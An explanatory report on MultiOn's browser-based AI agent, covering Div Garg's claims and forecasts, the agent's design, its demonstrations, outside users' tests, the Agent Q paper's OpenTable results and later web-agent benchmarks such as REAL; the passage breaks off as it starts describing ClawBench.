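# Div Garg and MultiOn's web agent: what was claimed, what was shown and how it performed

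## MultiOn's 2023 browser extension and how it worked

MultiOn was an AI agent that carried out tasks on the web. A user typed a request in ordinary English, such as for a burger or a flight, and the software opened pages, clicked buttons and filled in forms. Div Garg and Omar Shaya founded the company of the same name after meeting at Stanford University, and they released the agent's first version in early 2023 as a Chrome extension. Garg, the company's chief executive, left at the end of 2024, as MultiOn's *EOY Team and Business Updates* (2024) announced.

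Before MultiOn, Garg was a PhD student in AI, working on language models and reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and reward. Shaya was a business student who, according to MultiOn's launch announcement, had led consumer AI teams at Microsoft and Meta. They met in a Stanford course Garg had created on transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. In early 2024, Garg told Cerebral Valley, a technology newsletter, that he had dropped out of his PhD to start MultiOn, but in a later interview with the newsletter he said he was on leave from the PhD.

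Accounts differ on when MultiOn began. Krishnan (2024), in *Amazon Alexa Fund portfolio company MultiOn aims to be a personal assistant*, dates the idea to March 2022 and says Shaya started work that July, shortly before he met Garg. The first limited launch followed in January 2023. Garg has given both January and February 2023 as the start, probably referring to his own code rather than Shaya's idea. An outside source, Ben's Bites' *A web-browsing copilot* (2023), supports the earlier month. This newsletter issue, from about the end of January, describes a MultiOn plugin that used ChatGPT to order a burger in Palo Alto through the delivery service DoorDash. By November 2023, Krishnan writes, more than 30,000 people were on the waiting list for the next launch. That figure comes from an investor's promotional article, and a waiting list measures interest more than use.

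Garg told Reuters that he wanted a "personal AI friend" that might one day become Jarvis, the AI assistant in the Iron Man films. Carrier Management (2023) ran the story that July.

### What a browser agent does

A browser agent can order food from a restaurant's website, while a chatbot with web access can only look up the restaurant and summarise its menu. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) makes the same distinction, excluding any system that can fetch web content but can't click or type. Browser agents are appealing because they don't need an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. Many websites have no API, or only a partial or restricted one, as *Beyond Pixels* (2025) points out, so software has to use the pages built for people.

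Browser agents run in a loop, which *GapLeak* (2026) describes as observe, plan, act. The software captures the current state of the page and sends it to a language model with the user's request. The model picks the next action, the software carries it out, and the loop repeats on the resulting page. Each pass through the loop is called a step.

Web agents differ most in how they read the page. MultiOn in 2023 worked mainly from the DOM, the browser's structured internal description of a page, which has an entry for every button, field and piece of text. Other agents use screenshots. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) explains that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can select a button further down the page, while one that reads the DOM may already have that button in its input.

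### Why Garg chose an extension

MultiOn built its agent as a browser extension, while other startups ran theirs on remote servers and some aimed to build an assistant for the whole operating system. Garg explained the choice to Nathan Labenz in a July 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *The AI Copilot Revolution with Div Garg of MULTI·ON*, which remains the fullest account of how the early product worked. The extension took one click to install. More importantly, it ran in the user's own browser, where they were already logged in to sites such as DoorDash and Gmail. An agent on a remote server starts without those logins, and getting past each site's sign-in page is often the hardest part of the job.

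The extension also let the user step in. The agent could ask for help with a login page or a captcha, and if it got stuck, the user could click the correct item. When the agent failed to select a name in a list on GitHub, Labenz clicked it and the agent carried on. This required no special handling because the agent reread the page at every step and could continue from whatever the user had changed.

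Garg also planned for MultiOn to record those corrections and train its models on them, so that fewer would be needed over time. In late 2024, he said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Evolution of AI Agents* that the company had recorded millions of task runs this way, but that the data were noisy and it had to build a good deal of filtering to separate good demonstrations from bad ones.

An extension needs an open browser on the user's machine. Garg wanted people to be able to send a request from a phone and get a notification when the food was ready to order. That required running the agent in the cloud, which brought back the login problem. In July 2023 he said MultiOn had solved it, but he declined to explain how.

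### One step, and one burger

Garg told Labenz that the system had three parts. The first condensed the DOM into text. The second, the planner, was the language model that decided what to do next, at the time GPT-4. The third turned the planner's decision into something the browser could execute. The planner followed ReAct, a pattern from the research literature in which the model writes a short piece of reasoning before each action.

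Suppose a user logged in to DoorDash asks for a cheeseburger from somewhere nearby, and the agent has just opened the site. The page's code is very long, and most of it is layout. The first part of the system removes nearly all of it and leaves a short text that numbers each usable element: 14 is a search box, 15 is the delivery address, and 22 is a button for pickup orders. The planner receives this text along with the request. It writes a thought saying that it should search for burgers, then an action such as `type(14, "cheeseburger")`.

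That command is an illustration. Labenz supposed that MultiOn would rather not share its real command language, and the example borrows its style from *Go-Browse* (2025), an academic project whose agents use small commands such as click, scroll and type. MultiOn's software checked the command before running it, then translated it into the kind of browser events that a person's click and keystrokes would trigger. In the example, DoorDash responds with a list of restaurants. The software condenses the new page and numbers its elements, and the second step begins. In further steps, it chooses a restaurant, opens the burger's page, picks the options and fills the cart.

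Garg added the layer of commands because a small language with a fixed set of commands is much easier to check than JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, which GPT-4 could have written and run directly. A JavaScript program can do almost anything, so it is hard to tell in advance whether it will do what the user wanted. Garg also said the extra layer helped the agent cope with unfamiliar websites, though he gave no figures for this.

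The condensing stage is a weak point in the design because the planner receives only the text that this stage produces from the page. If that text leaves out the menu for removing onions, the planner has no number to choose for it. At first this stage consisted of hand-written rules. By July 2023 MultiOn was replacing them with a model that combined the DOM with a screenshot, and it kept the output as text so that its engineers could still read the planner's input.

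### The critic, the profile and the skills

MultiOn's agent ran in a loop, and its planner decided when to stop. The company was also experimenting with a critic, a separate model that judged whether the task was complete based on the user's request and the actions so far. Garg wanted the critic to also check each decision while the task was running and send corrections back to the planner.

Garg told Labenz that this approach had been "pretty reliable in practice", but he conceded the difficulty. An agent can get a confirmation number for a flight the user didn't mean to book. A critic helps only if it notices something the planner missed, and the two may well miss the same things when they work from the same condensed text. For purchases, his fallback was to have the agent ask the user before it pressed the buy button.

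The extension had a profile to help prevent mistakes caused by missing information about the user. In mid-2023 this was a text box where people could enter details such as their email address, their Zoom link or a preference for window seats. Garg compared it to a scratch pad. He also planned a second kind of memory that the agent would fill in itself. It would ask for an address the first time someone ordered a burger, then reuse it when the same person later wanted a haircut nearby. Something similar reached paying users in March 2024, when MultiOn invited them in its newsletter to try "order my regular coffee on doordash".

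A skill was a set of instructions, about the length of a note card, that told the agent how to handle a particular kind of job, such as following someone on Twitter or acting as a recruiter on LinkedIn. Users could write their own in plain language, and Garg wanted a shared directory from which the agent would pull the best skill for each site. The idea came from Voyager, an NVIDIA research project in which an agent playing Minecraft saved each procedure that worked as detailed code and reused it later. MultiOn stored only the written instructions, so its planner had to work out the individual clicks again on every run.

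Labenz was understandably surprised by this. GPT-4 already knew in outline how to book a flight but failed on the details, which the skills seemed to leave out. Garg answered that a plain instruction could include detail when necessary, much as a teacher might tell a student to click on a menu and not type into it. He also pointed out that stored code breaks when a website changes its layout, while an instruction like "search for the user and press follow" probably still works, and anyone can edit it if it doesn't. The drawback was that the agent had to solve the same problem again each time. Garg's eventual solution was to have a model write the code for a skill once and save it. In January 2024 he was still describing such a system as about a month away.

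### AutoGPT, BabyAGI and "never give up"

The best-known agents in 2023 were AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two open-source projects that appeared that March. Belcic, in *What is AutoGPT?*, describes how AutoGPT splits a broad goal into subtasks and works through them with OpenAI's models. Garg said both agents suffered from "task divergence," meaning that after making a mistake they drifted from the original goal and couldn't get back to it. His remedy was to tell the model, in MultiOn's prompt, to get as close as possible to the original objective and never to give up.

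Repeating the goal at every step is a sensible way to keep a language model on task and may well have helped, but Garg offered no comparison with and without the instruction. A persistent agent can also repeat the same useless action over and over, as MultiOn's did. The company advertised tasks of more than 100 steps "without any looping" in its changelog for version 0.9.0, but in its March 2024 newsletter it told users who had run into loops that a fix was still in progress.

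Garg also claimed that MultiOn came before these projects. He told Cerebral Valley that it was "literally the first agent" and that in its earliest weeks he had been hacking ChatGPT to make it work, before ChatGPT had an API. The Ben's Bites notice does date MultiOn to about two months before AutoGPT. But the claim is wrong for agents in general, since researchers had spent many years working on software that browses the web for people. *Beyond Pixels* cites an example from 2004.

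### Ten runs of the same request

Garg was fairly open about the product's main defect, its unpredictability. He told Labenz in July 2023 that the agent might show "slightly unpredictable behavior" if asked to do the same thing ten times, so users couldn't be sure what they would get. He said the company was working on reliability and predictability. He thought simple errands, such as booking a flight to Venice on a given date, were "mostly there", and that the product would be ready for people with no technical background in about three months. He considered arranging a week's trip to Italy still far off, because GPT-4 couldn't reason through 20 or more steps.

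The more steps an errand has, the more likely an agent is to fail. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and a single mistake ruins the errand, it completes a 20-step errand only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. Real agents can sometimes recover from a mistake, so these figures are too pessimistic, but they explain how an agent can look competent at every step and still fail to complete the errand.

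In summer 2023, Garg said MultiOn had 50,000 samples of web interactions and was starting to train Falcon 40B, an openly available model, on them, with the aim of dropping outside models altogether. By January 2024, he said in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Quest for Autonomous Web Agents with Div Garg*, the company was using open models it had fine-tuned, meaning trained further on its own kind of task, for much of the work. It still used GPT-4 for some of it, especially planning. Cost was a large part of the reason for the change. A simple errand took fewer than 20 steps and a research task perhaps 100. Garg put the maximum cost at 10 cents a step but thought more efficient models could reduce it to 2 or 3 cents, which would lower the cost of a 100-step task from $10 to $2 or $3.

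The prompts had also stayed small, averaging no more than 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Garg had found that models lost focus when he gave them more, even if the extra material was relevant to the user. So MultiOn let the model manage its own memory. Besides clicking and typing, it could now store information and fetch what it had stored earlier.

Garg said the agent worked best on short tasks within a single website, such as filling an Instacart basket with the ingredients for spaghetti. Looking up the next appointment in Google Calendar and then calling an Uber to get there was harder, because the agent had to remember what it had read on one site and use it on another. The company planned to work on this next.

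## The demonstrations, the developer API and what early users saw

MultiOn became known through its demonstrations. Garg posted videos on Twitter of the agent ordering food, reserving tables and booking a flight. He told Cerebral Valley that MultiOn got a million views there almost immediately. In its launch announcement, MultiOn claimed to be the first company to show an AI agent doing all three tasks.

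### A flight, a burger and a Cybertruck

When Labenz interviewed Garg for The Cognitive Revolution in July 2023, he called one of the videos "the world's first AI booked flight". E2B's *Book a flight or order a burger with MultiOn*, an entry in a directory of AI agents, guesses from the demo that a custom plugin let ChatGPT control Chrome on the user's own computer.

The video is decent evidence that the agent could get through a flight booking at least once. That was an achievement in the first half of 2023, when most agents struggled to reach a checkout page. But viewers can't tell how many attempts came before it. If an agent books the right flight one time in five, someone who records five attempts has a 67% chance of getting at least one good video, and ten attempts raise the chance to 89%. That video would look the same as one from an agent that works nine times in ten. Viewers also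 can't check whether the flight was the one the passenger wanted.

The food orders cost less to repeat and were easier to judge, since success meant the food arrived. Reuters used the DoorDash burger order in its July 2023 story on AI agents, which Carrier Management also ran, to illustrate how far the industry still was from the assistants of science fiction.

Garg told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution in January 2024 that MultiOn's final test was a manual check of whether the agent could actually call an Uber or get a burger delivered to your home. The company also had a set of test scenarios, such as a complicated DoorDash order, where a second model could check whether the right items were in the cart. MultiOn therefore had a way to measure what the videos left out, but Garg gave no scores in the interview. He talked about agents going from "90%, 95%" to nearly 100% once they could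 learn new websites by themselves, but he didn't say which tasks the lower figures described.

The most theatrical demonstration came in April 2024 at Imagination in Action, a summit at MIT. In a newsletter afterwards, MultiOn told its users that the agent had ordered a Tesla Cybertruck in front of the audience and that the truck "then arrived onstage". MultiOn didn't explain in the newsletter how the truck got there, or whether the agent paid for anything or only filled in a form. Nobody can deliver a car within minutes of an online order, so someone almost certainly arranged for a truck to be waiting, and its arrival is no evidence that the order went through.

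A live demonstration is better evidence than a video, because the presenter can't throw away a failed take. But the presenter chooses the website and can rehearse the exact request. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that fails half the time has an even chance of completing one live attempt.

### Garg's forecasts

In July 2023, Garg predicted that MultiOn would be ready for people with no technical background in about three months. Five other agent developers were more cautious, telling Reuters that month that the first systems that could reliably carry out multi-step tasks would come to market within a year, and only in narrow areas such as coding and marketing.

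Three months would have been October, but in January 2024 MultiOn was still in private beta, and Garg acknowledged that many people hadn't been able to try it. In his early 2024 interview with Cerebral Valley, he said more than 10,000 people had joined the beta and that anyone could download the extension.

By January, Garg was encouraging users to give the agent short tasks on a single website, which he told Labenz worked "really well". He suggested writing a to-do list and handing over one item at a time. He used the agent himself to send people non-disclosure agreements. He planned to add tasks that spanned several websites, then scheduled tasks, such as ordering a coffee every morning. He wanted to have many agents working in parallel behind a single chat window later in the year.

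Garg told Cerebral Valley that MultiOn had just run for 500 steps "without any issues". That would have been remarkable if a single mistake could ruin the run, because an agent would need to get each step right about 99.86% of the time to have even a 50% chance of finishing. But it was one run, on a task he didn't name, and a long research task can consist largely of scrolling, where a wrong move does no harm. His goal for the end of 2024 was for users to go from saying "this is very cool" to "this is incredible".

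Labenz interviewed Garg again just before Thanksgiving that year, for an episode of The Cognitive Revolution released on December 3. Garg said the technology had been "too early" in 2024, and he expected an explosion of applications in early 2025. Among other things, he thought asking an assistant to book a flight might start working. In July 2023 he had said MultiOn could already book a flight to Venice.

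Both statements can be true, because the agent seems to have been able to book a flight sometimes but not reliably. Like Garg, Labenz had been optimistic. He had predicted that agents would start to work by the end of 2023, and he admitted in January 2024 that they were behind his expectations.

Other companies' agents later managed to book with airlines. Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI Turns Searches to Sales* describes how Comet, the browser from the AI company Perplexity, completed a journalist's flight booking on Southwest's website. PhocusWire reports that Meta's Muse agent, launched in 2026, can book with airlines in its own browser.

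### What happened when Labenz tried it

The most detailed outside evidence on MultiOn comes from Labenz, who had early access and tried the agent before each of his three interviews with Garg. His complaints are more believable than his praise, because he clearly wanted the company to succeed and disclosed in the last interview that he was a very small investor in it.

In July 2023 Labenz asked the agent to add a colleague to a GitHub repository, and it did so after he made one click for it. He also asked for links to his three most-liked LinkedIn posts. The agent reached his feed but never gave him any links, and he couldn't tell whether it had got stuck or treated the task as finished. The LinkedIn request is a different kind of job from the GitHub one, though it sounds as easy. A person doing it by hand would have to scroll back through old posts, keep track of the likes on each and copy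 the right addresses, and no confirmation page would show that the answer was correct.

For the January 2024 interview, Garg suggested a test in which the agent would read Labenz's last ten tweets, look for interesting AI news on up to three sources, skip anything he had already covered and post no more than five short tweets. "Broadly, it did work," Labenz said. He thought the tweet it posted was below his usual standards, but none of the 5,000 people it reached questioned where it came from. That is weak evidence of quality, since few people would ask whether an unremarkable tweet had a human author. The completed task is more impressive because the agent had to remember what it had read on one site and use it on another, which Garg said it had trouble doing, but he had also chosen the prompt.

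Labenz concluded that month that MultiOn was "very limited in capability relative to a human assistant", though its successes were getting more impressive. In the same month, Krishnan wrote on Amazon's developer site that the agent could use the web "with the same degree of autonomy and ability as a person", and announced that Amazon would show it at CES, the consumer electronics fair. Amazon's Alexa Fund had invested in MultiOn. Labenz had used the product for months, and his description is much closer to what the tests found.

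In November 2024 Labenz tried a prototype of MultiOn's new phone app, as he described on The Cognitive Revolution. He asked for tickets to two American football games that week, the Detroit Lions on Thanksgiving and Michigan against Ohio State. The agent understood both requests and searched the ticket sites successfully, but a couple of times it reported trouble finding tickets that were on the screen in front of him. He and Garg didn't settle on a cause. Labenz suspected that the ticket companies' defences against bots contributed, while Garg said that an agent reads a different version of the page from the one a person sees, so it can miss something obvious and also click on things that are invisible to the user.

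Labenz also had the agent shop for Thanksgiving dinner on the grocery service Instacart. When it reached a page that required an account, he typed his email address into the chat and then pasted in the confirmation code from his inbox so that the agent could continue. The original extension had avoided this kind of step by running in a browser where the user was already logged in.

He found the progress since January "pretty obvious" but concluded that the system was "not a viable substitute for a human assistant". He said he would bet on himself in a race against the agent. A handful of tasks over 16 months, on a product that kept changing, isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but the results suggest that the agent often completed most of a task and then needed someone to help finish it.

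There is little evidence beyond these tests. Spark AI's *Meet the Next Gen of AI Agents that Automates Tasks Autonomously*, a newsletter by an early user, lists jobs that its author gave the agent, including scheduling a car wash and messaging a wedding venue about prices. It appears to list only successes and doesn't mention failures. E2B's directory has nearly the same list, including the car wash and the wedding venue, so the two probably count as one source. Garg told Cerebral Valley that several technology YouTubers had reviewed MultiOn very positively, but this is his own summary of their reviews.

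The press mostly wrote about the idea. Reuters reported no test, though eight developers told its reporters that the agents of the time were proofs of concept that often froze or suggested something senseless. Wikipedia's *Divyansh Garg* lists two later articles, by John Werner in Forbes in May 2024 and by Anissa Gardizy in The Information that June. The passage of Werner's article in Lifeboat Foundation's *MultiOn Innovates With Virtual Agents* (2024) contrasts a routine purchase, such as a hamburger, with complex and high-stakes ones, then turns to the company's mission statement. Forbes was not a detached observer, since the summit where MultiOn ordered the Cybertruck carried its name. Gardizy's headline, "Could This Startup Be Amazon's Horse in the Agent Race?", was about corporate strategy.

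### An English-language replacement for Playwright

MultiOn also sold the agent to developers through an API, which was still in beta in January 2024. A developer who wants a program to operate a website usually writes a script with a tool such as Playwright, which controls a browser through code. The script has to specify every step, such as opening an address, finding a box by its label, typing text and pressing a button. With MultiOn's API, the developer would write the instruction in English and the agent would work out the steps. Garg told Labenz that people using Playwright should perhaps be using MultiOn instead.

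The developer's program opens a session at a web address, sends an instruction and limits the number of steps. The agent can send back screenshots as it works. At the end it returns its answer in prose or in a structured format that another program can read.

Labenz had a use for this at his company, Waymark, which makes videos for small businesses and starts by collecting text and pictures from the customer's website. Its software picked up every image, including many Facebook and Twitter icons. He wondered whether he could ask the API for the ten most important images instead, and Garg thought he could. This is probably the best kind of job for such an agent, because every customer's website is different, so a fixed script can't pick out the pictures that matter, and a bad choice does little harm.

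The case for an agent is weaker when a company repeats the same job on one website. A Playwright script costs almost nothing to run once someone has written it, and it does the same thing each time. In late 2024 Garg objected that scripts break whenever the website changes, repeating his earlier objection to storing skills as code. He's right, but a broken script often stops with an error message, while an agent may carry on and do the wrong thing.

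A lesson in Garg's online course on browser agents shows the API at work and is more revealing than the polished videos. The instructor asks the agent to subscribe to a newsletter under Garg's name, specifying the country and job title and advising it on how to handle the dropdown menus. The agent fills in the name and email address, then appears to reach its step limit, and the instructor tells it to continue. It selects the country but skips the job title. When the instructor points this out, the agent asks for confirmation, gets it, then selects the title and presses subscribe.

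The agent needed three further messages from a person to fill in a short, single-page form, even though the answers had been supplied in advance. The instructor acknowledged that the agent might forget steps or need more guidance, but still described it as working "fully autonomously". Earlier in the lesson, while the agent was slowly scrolling through a list of courses, the instructor said they would speed up the recording afterwards. This is normal in a teaching video, but it makes demonstration videos poor evidence of speed.

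### Speed and cost

Garg told Labenz in January 2024 that the agent was still slow. He wanted it to work at 10 times human speed or better, because people would then have a clear reason to use it. Labenz said that in Garg's place he would have aimed for the highest possible completion rate and ignored speed and cost. Garg answered that he was building a product, not a research project, and that performance would improve automatically as the field matured. He also thought speed and accuracy helped each other, since condensing a web page well improves both.

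It was a very ambitious target. Suppose a person takes three minutes to order a burger. Ten times faster is 18 seconds, and if the order takes 20 steps, the agent has less than a second for each, including page loading. Running many agents at once is a more realistic way to save people time, and Garg had talked since 2023 about one person having 100 of them at work. For a single errand, though, a fast agent doesn't save time if it gets the errand wrong. By late 2024 Garg had moved close to Labenz's view, at least for purchases and other actions that are hard to undo. He thought many people would accept a wait of perhaps 20 minutes if the agent did the job reliably.

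Cost was a more immediate problem. Labenz traced Garg's upper limit of 10 cents a step to GPT-4's pricing, under which a 5,000-token prompt cost about 5 cents before any output. Garg hoped to reach 2 to 3 cents, roughly what MultiOn paid to run its own models on rented hardware.

At the higher rate, a 20-step errand cost $2, which is a small addition to the price of a plane ticket but a large one to the price of a burger. If the tweeting test took the 100 steps that Garg gave for a research task, each of Labenz's five permitted tweets would have cost at least $2. If the agent completes half of its attempts, each finished errand costs twice as much, and the user still has to deal with the failures. Garg said it was very hard to build a consumer product for millions of people on GPT-4 at those prices. Labenz's access was subsidised, and the company planned to offer a free version and charge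 for a better one.

### Digital chores

Garg wanted MultiOn to become what Siri, Apple's voice assistant, "could never be". According to the Reuters story, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already called Siri and its rivals, including Microsoft's own Cortana, "dumb as a rock".

Labenz had a practical interest in how MultiOn compared with human assistants because he advised Athena, a friend's executive assistant company. In July 2023, Garg told him that MultiOn would supplement assistants, who would coordinate an agent instead of clicking through a hundred different services themselves. He gave much the same answer in January 2024 and added that replacing professional help might be possible in 2025 or later. He thought people who had never been able to afford an assistant would gain most at first.

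He expected agents to take over what he called "digital chores", the repetitive online work that people do only because the technology isn't good enough. He said jobs made up of such chores would disappear and others would replace them, as happened when computers replaced typewriters and created a need for programmers. He imagined people managing agents, teaching them and checking how they worked together. This is a reasonable guess about the kinds of work that might appear, but we can't infer from the typewriter example how many new jobs there would be, or whether the people who lost the old ones could do them.

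In 2024 the more pressing question was whether MultiOn saved users any work. Labenz pointed out that new users often didn't know what to ask for. Asking the agent to search Google only added a step, because they could have typed the search themselves. If they asked for something complicated, the agent typically failed. It could manage errands like a grocery order, which were simple but long enough to be tedious, though someone still had to check the cart before paying.

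## Agent Q and the 95 percent booking result

In August 2024 MultiOn published a success rate, which its videos had never included. Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) reported in *Agent Q* that a web agent had completed 95.4% of restaurant bookings on OpenTable, a live reservation site. Most of the team, including Garg, worked at MultiOn, and two members were at Stanford. The agent ran on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, which the team trained specifically to book tables. This agent wasn't the product that Labenz had been trying.

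### How the training worked

As in the 2023 extension, the agent read a condensed version of each page and replied with short commands such as click and type. Agent Q changed how the model chose between commands and learned from the results.

Suppose a user wants a table for two at a particular restaurant on Friday at 7 p.m. On OpenTable's home page, the model proposes several actions, such as typing the restaurant's name into the search box, opening the date menu, or clicking on a restaurant the site is promoting. A critic, which is a second call to a language model, then ranks these proposals by how likely they are to help.

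Next, the system picks an action, carries on to the end of the booking and adds the success or failure to the record of every action it took along the way. Then it goes back and tries again, perhaps branching off at a different page. This is Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. At each branch, the search favours actions with a good record but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried, so that it doesn't settle on the first path that works.

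After enough attempts, each action has its own success rate. If typing the restaurant's name led to a booking in three attempts out of four, its rate is 0.75, and if clicking on the promoted restaurant never did, its rate is 0. These rates are noisy when there are only a few attempts, because the system learns whether it succeeded only at the end of a long sequence. So Putta and colleagues combined them with the critic's ranking:

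value of an action = α × (success rate in the search) + (1 − α) × (score from the critic's ranking)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the search gets.

The last stage is direct preference optimization, or DPO. The system takes two actions it tried on the same page, one with a clearly higher value than the other, and adjusts the model to make the better action more likely relative to the worse one. Training the model to imitate only successful bookings would be simpler, but it would discard the failures. A failed booking may contain a dozen good steps and one bad one, and comparing actions on the same page helps find the bad one.

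### The OpenTable results

The team generated booking requests by combining restaurants, dates, times and user details. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, judged each attempt. A booking counted as complete if the agent set the right date, time and party size, entered the user's details correctly and clicked the button to complete the reservation. A booking took 13.9 steps on average.

| Agent | Success rate |
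|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, zero-shot | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 after simple fine-tuning on successful runs | 67.2% |
| Llama 3 after DPO on whole runs | 71.8% |
| Agent Q without the critic's feedback | 75.2% |
| Agent Q | 81.7% |
| Simple fine-tuning, with search at run time | 84.3% |
| Agent Q, with search at run time | 95.4% |

MultiOn's publicity concentrated on the jump from 18.6% to 81.7%, which is real but overstates the new method's contribution. Simple fine-tuning had already raised the score to 67.2%, about three-quarters of the gain. Agent Q's more elaborate training added another 14.5 percentage points, which is still a substantial improvement because it cut the failure rate from about 33% to 18%. Llama 3 was also a weak starting point, since GPT-4o scored 62.6% without any training on OpenTable.

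The 95 percent figure depends on search at run time. Before committing to a booking, the agent explores several paths through the website, as it did in training. Search raised the simply fine-tuned model's score from 67.2% to 84.3%, a slightly larger gain than Agent Q's and a higher score than Agent Q reached without search. Combining Agent Q's training with search worked much better than using either alone.

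The *Agent Q* lesson in Garg's later online course blurs this distinction. The instructor calls 95.4% an "amazing score" for the complete method and describes 81.7% as the result without tree search. But the 81.7% model had also learned from tree search during training and only went without it while making the booking.

### What 95.4% leaves out

The result is limited to one kind of task, booking a table, on one website, OpenTable. It doesn't show how the trained model would perform on DoorDash or an airline's website.

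The figure's precision is also unclear, because the paper doesn't give the number of test bookings. If there were about 100, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. GPT-4V supplied both the success signal in training and the final score. If it tended to overlook a certain kind of mistake, the model could have learned to make that mistake and still passed the test. For instance, the four criteria don't mention booking the right restaurant, though GPT-4V may have checked it anyway.

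Search is the more serious problem for a product, because an agent that explores has to make mistakes and then undo them. It can easily go back after opening the wrong restaurant's page, but sending an email or making a payment is much harder to undo. Putta and colleagues warned that the agent might make many errors while searching that would be hard to reverse, especially in payments and communications, and they suggested extra safety critics and human involvement. For ordinary errands, 81.7% is the fairer guide to what the method could deliver, since it doesn't require the agent to try out actions on a live site first.

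An agent with a success rate of 81.7% on these bookings would do much worse on longer tasks. If each step fails independently of the others, completing 81.7% of 13.9-step bookings means getting about 98.6% of steps right. At that rate, an agent would complete a 100-step task only about 23% of the time. The 95.4% result implies roughly 99.7% per step, or 71% over 100 steps. Like the earlier per-step figures, these are only an illustration. On the same assumption, the untrained Llama 3 got almost nine steps in ten right and still failed more than four bookings in five.

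The team also tested the method on WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a description. They started from a different open model, which scored 28.6%. Agent Q with search reached 50.5%, effectively tying the average human score of 50.0%. This time search accounted for nearly all of the gain, since it raised the original model's score to 48.4% without further training.

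### The launch and what followed

MultiOn announced the OpenTable result as a "340% jump", which is correct for the rise from 18.6% to 81.7%. Its August newsletter incorrectly called the same gain a "440% Improvement", apparently because the new score was about 440% of the old one.

Technology sites, including Dataconomy, repeated the announcement without testing anything. TechBriefly's *How MultiON AI Agent Q is changing AI* (2024) described the agent's abilities as "validated in real-world environments", though the validation was MultiOn's own experiment on a single site. A writer at the newsletter TheTechOasis thought Agent Q was the first agent to surpass humans at web navigation "in narrow settings". The paper's only comparison with humans was on WebShop, where the result was nearly a tie.

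MultiOn announced Agent Q in August, when people on X were already speculating about strawberries. Everyday AI's *GPT-5?* traces the rumours to Project Strawberry, formerly called Q*, which was reportedly an OpenAI effort to build a model with advanced reasoning that could navigate the internet by itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had encouraged the speculation with a post about summer in the garden, and some people suspected that the mysterious accounts spreading the rumours were themselves AI agents. The timing helped MultiOn find a receptive audience for a web agent with that name. The name need not refer to Q*, since Q is the standard symbol in reinforcement learning for the value of an action.

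MultiOn said Agent Q would be available to developers and consumers "later this year" and opened a waitlist. In the description of a talk listed in AI Tinkerers' *Agent Q Projects*, the company promised it in "upcoming launches to our partners". MultiOn doesn't seem to have announced a release after that, and Garg had left by the end of the year. Parts of the method may have gone into the product quietly, but there is no evidence that customers ever used an agent with a success rate close to the paper's.

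No outside team appears to have replicated the OpenTable result either. Replication would be difficult because the website keeps changing and a tester would be completing real reservations. The idea that search improves web agents has better support. In *ExACT*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) developed another form of Monte Carlo tree search for web agents and reported gains with GPT-4o. So search quite plausibly helped on OpenTable, though nobody has confirmed by how much.

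### REAL, a harder test from the same researcher

Eight months after Agent Q, Garg's next company, AGI, Inc., released a much broader test. *REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) has 112 tasks on working copies of 11 popular websites, including DashDish for DoorDash, FlyUnified for United Airlines and OpenDining for OpenTable. Prices, dates and availability never change, so every agent faces the same conditions. After a task that involves an action, such as a booking, a program compares the website's stored data with what it should contain. A language model grades answers to questions. Some tasks are impossible, such as booking a flight that doesn't exist, and the agent has to report that it can't do them.

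The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, completed 41.07% of the tasks, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 38.39% and OpenAI's o3 at 34.82%. GPT-4o, which had booked 62.6% of its tables in the Agent Q experiment, scored 14.29%. The two tests used different agent software and different checks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that success at booking restaurants is a poor predictor of success at other tasks. The two most difficult sites were the flight site FlyUnified and a copy of the freelance marketplace Upwork.

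A typical failure involved shopping for two items. The agent added the first to the cart, missed the button for the second and checked out as if it had added both. In 2023, Garg had wanted MultiOn's critic to catch this kind of mistake. Garg and colleagues expected agents with search and further training, like Agent Q, to do better than their basic agent, but they didn't report a score for Agent Q.

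Garg's blog post *Introducing REAL Bench* reported a score of 45% for his company's unreleased agent, ahead of Anthropic's Computer Use at 41% and the agent frameworks Browser Use at 31% and Stagehand at 19%. Browser Use and Stagehand ran on GPT-4o, but Garg didn't name the model behind his own agent. OpenAI's computer-using agent scored only 7%. When the researchers looked at its runs, they found that it was easily distracted and often skipped the final steps.

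Garg also argued that if an agent can do a task on one of the copies, it should be able to do it on the actual website. That's too optimistic, because the copies start with the user already logged in, and his team removed captchas and bot detection, which are among the main obstacles on real sites. A high score on REAL is therefore necessary for a good web agent but not sufficient.

Garg and colleagues later published REAL at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and other researchers have used it. *WAREX* (2025), a study of web agents' reliability, ran all 112 tasks but graded them with REAL's language-model judge because the judge was more accurate than the fixed check of stored data. Some of the original failures may therefore have been grading errors.

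In *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents*, Bi, Hu and Nasir (2025) ran their company's agent five times on each task. Its average score across several models was 40.3%, rising to 44.1% when it could consult a memory of what its earlier actions had led to. On tasks it completed at least once, it succeeded in 74.5% of runs without the memory and 79.0% with it. It therefore failed at least a fifth of the time on tasks it was able to do, which is the unpredictability that Garg had described to Labenz in 2023.

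In *What is REAL Bench?*, AGI, Inc. has since advertised a far higher score for its agent, 99.8% on 1,000 shopping tasks. The agent did these tasks on one of REAL's website copies, which has no bot detection, and the score is not from the 112-task benchmark. Like the OpenTable figure, it shows that an agent can become very reliable at one kind of task.

### Everyday web tasks in 2026

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what MultiOn had promised. It gave agents 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, including purchases, appointments and job applications. The researchers' software blocked only the final request that would have placed the order or sent the form. A language model then compared each attempt with a person's successful one.

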